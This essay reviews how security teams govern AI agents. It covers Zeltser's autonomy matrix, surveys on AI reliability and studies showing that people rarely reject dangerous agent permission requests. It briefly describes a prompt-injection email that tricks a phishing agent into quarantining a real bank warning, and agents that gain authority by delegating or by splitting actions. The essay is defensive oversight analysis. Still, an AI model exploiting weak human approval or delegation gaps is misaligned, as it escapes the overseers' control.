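Zeltser and Yu's survey gives some idea of what companies do in practice. SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) invited anyone whose job included securing AI to answer ten questions anonymously, and Zeltser asked readers to pass the survey to a peer. Many of the more than 300 volunteers who completed it probably already followed Zeltser, Yu or SANS. They may pay more attention to AI security than their peers do, so the results could make companies in general look better prepared than they are.

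*My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) ranks the sources of respondents' controls. General-purpose tools that respondents already had came first, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, controls that companies built themselves, and specialized AI security products. The ranking reflects what companies use and doesn't measure how well the controls work.

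AI-generated code was the asset respondents most often reported having. Fewer than half of the organizations with such code had a dedicated control for it, and almost no respondents named it as their biggest worry. Zeltser suggests that they either trust their existing code security tools or haven't thought much about the question. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because a "dedicated" control means one set up specifically for that asset, and a company that scans all its code the same way might report having none. Such scanning may be fine for code written by the company's engineers, but the finance employee's app never goes through the scanner. Zeltser advises finding out how much AI-generated code comes from outside engineering and where it runs.

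The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half the organizations. Zeltser thinks many organizations that hadn't settled who was accountable lacked dedicated controls because they hadn't made a deliberate decision about securing AI. He tells them to start by choosing who is responsible.

Naming an owner is sensible and takes little effort, but the correlation doesn't show that it leads to better controls. The cause could run the other way, if buying a control forces a company to decide who will run it. A larger security budget could also produce both an owner and more controls. The same person answered both questions, and a junior analyst might not know who was accountable or which controls existed. The group without settled accountability was only about 40 people, so a few different answers could noticeably change the result.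 Following companies before and after they named an owner would be a better test.

Orchestration tools, runtime AI data and agent identities, the assets that make AI agents work, were the least likely to have dedicated controls. Respondents also named the last two most often as their biggest worries, so in this case they seem to know that their existing tools may not be enough. Zeltser recommends working out which parts of an agent resemble assets the company already defends and which need their own controls. Which controls an agent needs also depends on how much autonomy the company gives it.

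## How much authority to give AI agents on a security team

Security teams also run agents of their own, for example to remove phishing emails or cut infected computers off the network. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), Zeltser offers a table for deciding what such agents may do without asking. It has one row for each security workflow in which a mistake by the AI would be costly or hard to reverse, even if a person still approves every action. In each row, a leader records five decisions:

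- Autonomy: which kinds of action the AI may take, and how independently it may take each one.
- Accountable person: who is accountable for the AI's actions and decides whether to renew, raise or lower its autonomy.
- Gate: which actions a person approves in advance, overrides or rolls back, and who does so.
- Residual risk: what harm could still happen, and which safeguard limits it.
- Reevaluation trigger: which events reopen the decision, and when the AI's autonomy expires.

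Without this record, a team has to rely on tool settings and the memory of whoever set up its agents to work out what they are allowed to do. Zeltser suggests starting with two or three rows that describe the authority agents already have.

### Levels and classes of action

Zeltser uses five levels of autonomy.

| Level | Who acts | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0, Manual | A person | All the work, without AI |
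| L1, Advisory | A person | Acts on the AI's recommendations and drafts |
| L2, Supervised | The AI | Approves each action before it takes effect |
| L3, Conditional | The AI, within set limits | Handles exceptions |
| L4, Independent | The AI | Audits the actions afterward |

The biggest increase in authority is from L2 to L3, where the AI begins acting without approval for each action.

An agent doesn't get one overall level. Leaders choose a level for each of five classes of action:

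- Read: look up data, such as logs, tickets or mailboxes.
- Write: change something in a way the AI can reverse within the same system.
- Send: communicate with anyone outside the team that runs the agent.
- Spend: commit money, credits or computing quota.
- Delete: remove something, or destroy information that only a saved copy or a rebuild can bring back.

Zeltser calls each combination of a class and a level a "grant." For example, an agent with Read at L4 and Send at L1 could search tickets freely and draft replies, but a person would have to send them.

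Write and Delete are the hardest classes to tell apart. Zeltser's test is to list every change an action makes in the system where the AI is working. If the AI could undo all of those changes there with the authority it already has, the action is a Write; otherwise, it's a Delete. Restoring a saved copy doesn't count as undoing.

Isolating a computer is a Write, because the agent can reconnect it through the same security product. Quarantining a file is a Delete, because the agent removes the file from its original location and it can be restored only from a copy that the product erases after a set number of days. Killing a running program is also a Delete, since its memory is lost even if the program restarts.

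Zeltser argues that the class should describe the agent's authority, regardless of the safeguards around it. The resulting classification seems backwards at first, because restoring a quarantined file may take one click, while isolating the wrong server could halt a business. But if safeguards counted, a team could relabel a dangerous action by adding a backup, and the label would be wrong if the backup failed.

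The class is therefore a poor guide to severity. Giving someone access to a customer database counts as a Write, even though that person could copy the data before the agent withdraws the access. Leaders still have to judge each workflow. Zeltser would give an agent more freedom to restart stuck services than to kill suspicious programs, because killing a program could destroy evidence in its memory.

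### Where a person has to approve

Zeltser decides where to require human approval by weighing how much damage a wrong action could do (its blast radius) against how quickly someone could undo it. Turning off a firewall rule in a lab might inconvenience a few engineers, but turning one off in production might affect customers. If nobody could reverse the action fast enough to limit the damage, a person should approve it first.

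A team can often give an agent more autonomy by making its mistakes recoverable. Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing emails. If it quarantines them instead of erasing them, an administrator can restore a legitimate message, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. The action is still a Delete, but the agent performs it at a higher level of autonomy.

Workflows with untrusted content, such as incoming email, need more caution because of prompt injection. Zeltser sets every class whose mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse to L2 or lower. If a grant has to stay higher, he tightens its limits, such as which systems the agent can change. He also narrows what the agent can read, since hidden instructions could make it look up data the workflow doesn't need.

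This is hard to apply to the phishing agent. An attacker could write an email that tricks the agent into quarantining a genuine fraud warning from the company's bank. The team could recover the warning, but only if someone noticed it was missing. A team might want to require approval before the agent removes mail from a short list of important senders.

When an agent plans a chain of actions, the team applies the lowest autonomy level among them to the whole chain before the first step. For example, a chain that includes one L2 action needs approval from the start. The same rule applies when several agents share the steps.

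An agent also shouldn't gain authority by delegating. If it may draft messages but not send them, it shouldn't be able to pass a draft to an agent that can. Zeltser warns that giving each agent its own identity with narrow permissions won't prevent such workarounds, so buyers of agent identity products should check how they handle delegation.

### The endpoint isolation example

One of Zeltser's sample rows covers endpoint isolation, which means cutting a computer off the network when security software detects an attack. The agent has Read at L4 and Write at L2, so it investigates freely but needs an analyst's approval for each isolation. The incident response lead must approve isolating a server or more than five workstations. The manager of the security operations center, which monitors for attacks, is accountable for the agent.

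The remaining risk is that the agent isolates a machine the business depends on. Every isolation therefore alerts the on-call lead, and the help desk can release a machine within minutes.

If the agent's isolations are accurate for a full quarter, that justifies raising Write to L3. The agent could then isolate up to five workstations per incident on its own, but only after a high-confidence detection. Two false isolations in a quarter would justify returning it to L2.

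Suppose the retailer has given its agent more authority, and the agent now plans to isolate six workstations. That is one more than it may isolate on its own, so it needs approval before isolating any of them. If it had already isolated five when it found the sixth, it would need approval only for the sixth.

This prevents an agent from splitting a large action into small ones that it may take alone. But an attacker could keep using all six machines while the agent waits for an answer. For fast-moving attacks, the retailer might depart from Zeltser's rule and let the agent isolate the first five while it asks about the rest. The retailer should also check how its software groups alerts, because the agent could isolate 15 machines without asking if an outbreak were recorded as three incidents.

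Every grant of autonomy expires. Zeltser suggests matching the default period to an existing cycle, such as the annual policy review, and adjusting it for riskier workflows. On the expiration date, grants above L2 drop to L2 until the accountable person renews them based on the agent's recent record. A significant change to the AI model also reopens the decision, since the agent's autonomy was based on its performance with the old model.

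For the isolation agent, the drop applies to Read as well as Write, so a person would have to approve every query. Zeltser intends this inconvenience to prompt a renewal. But if the retailer missed the renewal date, its analysts could face dozens of requests during an attack and start approving them without reviewing them.

Zeltser says the values in his sample rows are invented. A company with 40 workstations might choose a lower limit than one with 40,000. The clean quarter needs the most adjustment because it measures time rather than the number of cases. If the agent made 20 isolations in that quarter without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. After 100 clean isolations, it could be as high as about 3%. The retailer should set a minimum number of cases and count the wrong proposals that analysts rejected, since those never become false isolations.

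### What Zeltser borrowed and what he calls new

Zeltser adapted the levels from SAE's standard for driving automation. He credits Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, who in 2000 proposed setting automation separately for four types of function. Their four types were stages of information processing, while his classes are kinds of authority that a leader can grant or withdraw. The idea of expiration comes from security policy exceptions, which the US Government Accountability Office documented in 1999. The idea of earning autonomy comes from medical residency.

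Zeltser calls the five classes of action and the five-column record new. He describes applying a default expiration to AI grants as his own adaptation. The chain rule wasn't in the August version of *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, but he had added it by early November. He notes that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has a related requirement.

### Calculating autonomy instead

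Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, also adapted the driving levels. But where Zeltser asks a leader to judge, they propose a formula:

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

Here A is autonomy, C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is trust in the AI, which depends on the AI's explainability, past performance and uncertainty. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the two λ values are weights.

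Suppose isolating a server has a complexity of 0.3 and a risk of 0.9, and both weights are 0.5. With trust at 0.2, autonomy is 0.52, which falls in Level 2, where the AI waits for approval of critical actions. Raising trust to 0.5 increases autonomy to 0.70, enough for Level 3, where analysts supervise and step in for exceptions. With complete trust, autonomy is 1 however risky the task is.

That last result is a good reason not to use the formula as a policy. The formula also has no separate term for reversibility, which is central to Zeltser's approach. But a good record can outweigh irreversibility in his approach too. In his sample row for cleaning up old firewall rules, two clean quarters justify letting the AI permanently delete rules within set limits, although it first disables each rule and the team keeps a copy.

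Mohsin and colleagues tested an AI assistant called CyberAlly in simulated attacks on a port. At first, people checked all its output, and it gained autonomy as analysts came to trust it. The researchers report that false positives fell from 70% to 35% and that the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. Analysts sometimes had to reverse its mistaken blocks. The results support giving security teams an AI assistant, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from raising its autonomy. A real company would also have messier data and more to lose from isolating a system by mistake.

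### How reliable security teams find AI

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports on 536 security and IT practitioners whose organizations were using AI or planning to. Only 41% said their organizations used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% said the use was informal. Zeltser cites both figures as evidence that leaders need a way to make these decisions.

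In 2026, 63% of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. The share using AI in their security strategy also rose, from 50% to 78%, so the increase in reported shortcomings doesn't necessarily mean AI got worse.

About two-thirds of respondents said an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. These counts aren't error rates, and a team that consults AI thousands of times might reasonably tolerate 20 bad answers.

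In the SANS Institute survey, 37% of respondents said they were confident in AI making incident response decisions without human involvement, and only 30% said the same about confirming that a threat is real. The isolation agent would need to do both well. Only 25% of practitioners tracked the share of real threats their AI caught, so many teams may lack the evidence to justify giving an agent more authority. SANS lists 14 sponsors of the survey, including Microsoft, Google and Wiz, but these findings are unlikely to help companies sell AI.

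The research review *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in critical security work.

The evidence for letting agents read is better. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security operations center. The researchers built an agent that could query the center's systems and draft reports but couldn't change anything. Analysts used it voluntarily for the last four months of the fieldwork and reused its output in their final reports in more than 90% of cases. It saved the heaviest users an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, though the comparison relied on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. In Zeltser's terms, the agent had Read at L4, and people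 made the decisions.

### Whether people check what they approve

The safety of L2 depends on the person approving the agent's actions. Most of the recent evidence about such approvals comes from programming, where agents often ask permission to run commands.

The most worrying results are in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

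Anthropic was promoting the classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. A security analyst who knows that isolating the wrong machine could close a store would probably do better. Even so, the decline over a session is a serious problem for anyone relying on L2, because security teams also handle long runs of mostly harmless alerts.

Developers who review agents' code carefully don't seem much more careful about approving agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving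 agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't. The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, but people seem unlikely to exaggerate their carelessness.

Approval requests can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which actions were approved automatically and 31 in which the request didn't tell the user enough. For example, approving a command to run a script doesn't help if the user can't see what the script does.

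Zeltser's approach reduces this problem by reserving approval for actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo, which should mean fewer requests. His chain rule may also help, because Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented but only 3% of individual requests. Users were at least reading the plans, though they may have rejected many for reasons other than safety.

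None of the five metrics Zeltser proposes measures whether approvers are paying attention. They cover overdue renewals, slow changes after a trigger, renewals without evidence, mismatches between recorded and actual permissions, and incidents caused by the AI's autonomy. The retailer could add a test like Anthropic's by occasionally sending analysts a request to isolate an obviously healthy machine, with the isolation disabled. It should also show them the evidence for each request. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts used their agent's work more when it was easy to verify, and added screenshots of its sources to make verification easier.

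A classifier could also screen requests, but it might not detect that one ordinary-looking computer runs the retailer's warehouse. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Enforcing the decisions

Zeltser acknowledges that few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another proceed. Outlook, for example, has a separate permission for sending mail, but some of Gmail's broader permissions combine sending with reading. If a product can't enforce a grant, he tells the team to record the gap and add a manual check. If a manual check won't work, the team should lower the grant to a level it can enforce.

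The manual check has to suit the action. A review every evening might be acceptable for isolating spare laptops, but it would be useless for permanent deletions. If the retailer's email product can't hold deletions for approval, the safest choice is L1, where the agent recommends deletions and a person carries them out.

An agent that works in several workflows creates a similar problem, because it could use the permissions from the most permissive row in all of them. Zeltser recommends giving the agent a separate identity for each workflow and not letting it choose which one to use. If the tools can't support that, the agent should run at the strictest level recorded for each class.

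All of this depends on logs of what the agent did and what people approved. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Without these logs, a security team couldn't audit an agent at L4 or show that its record justified giving it more authority.
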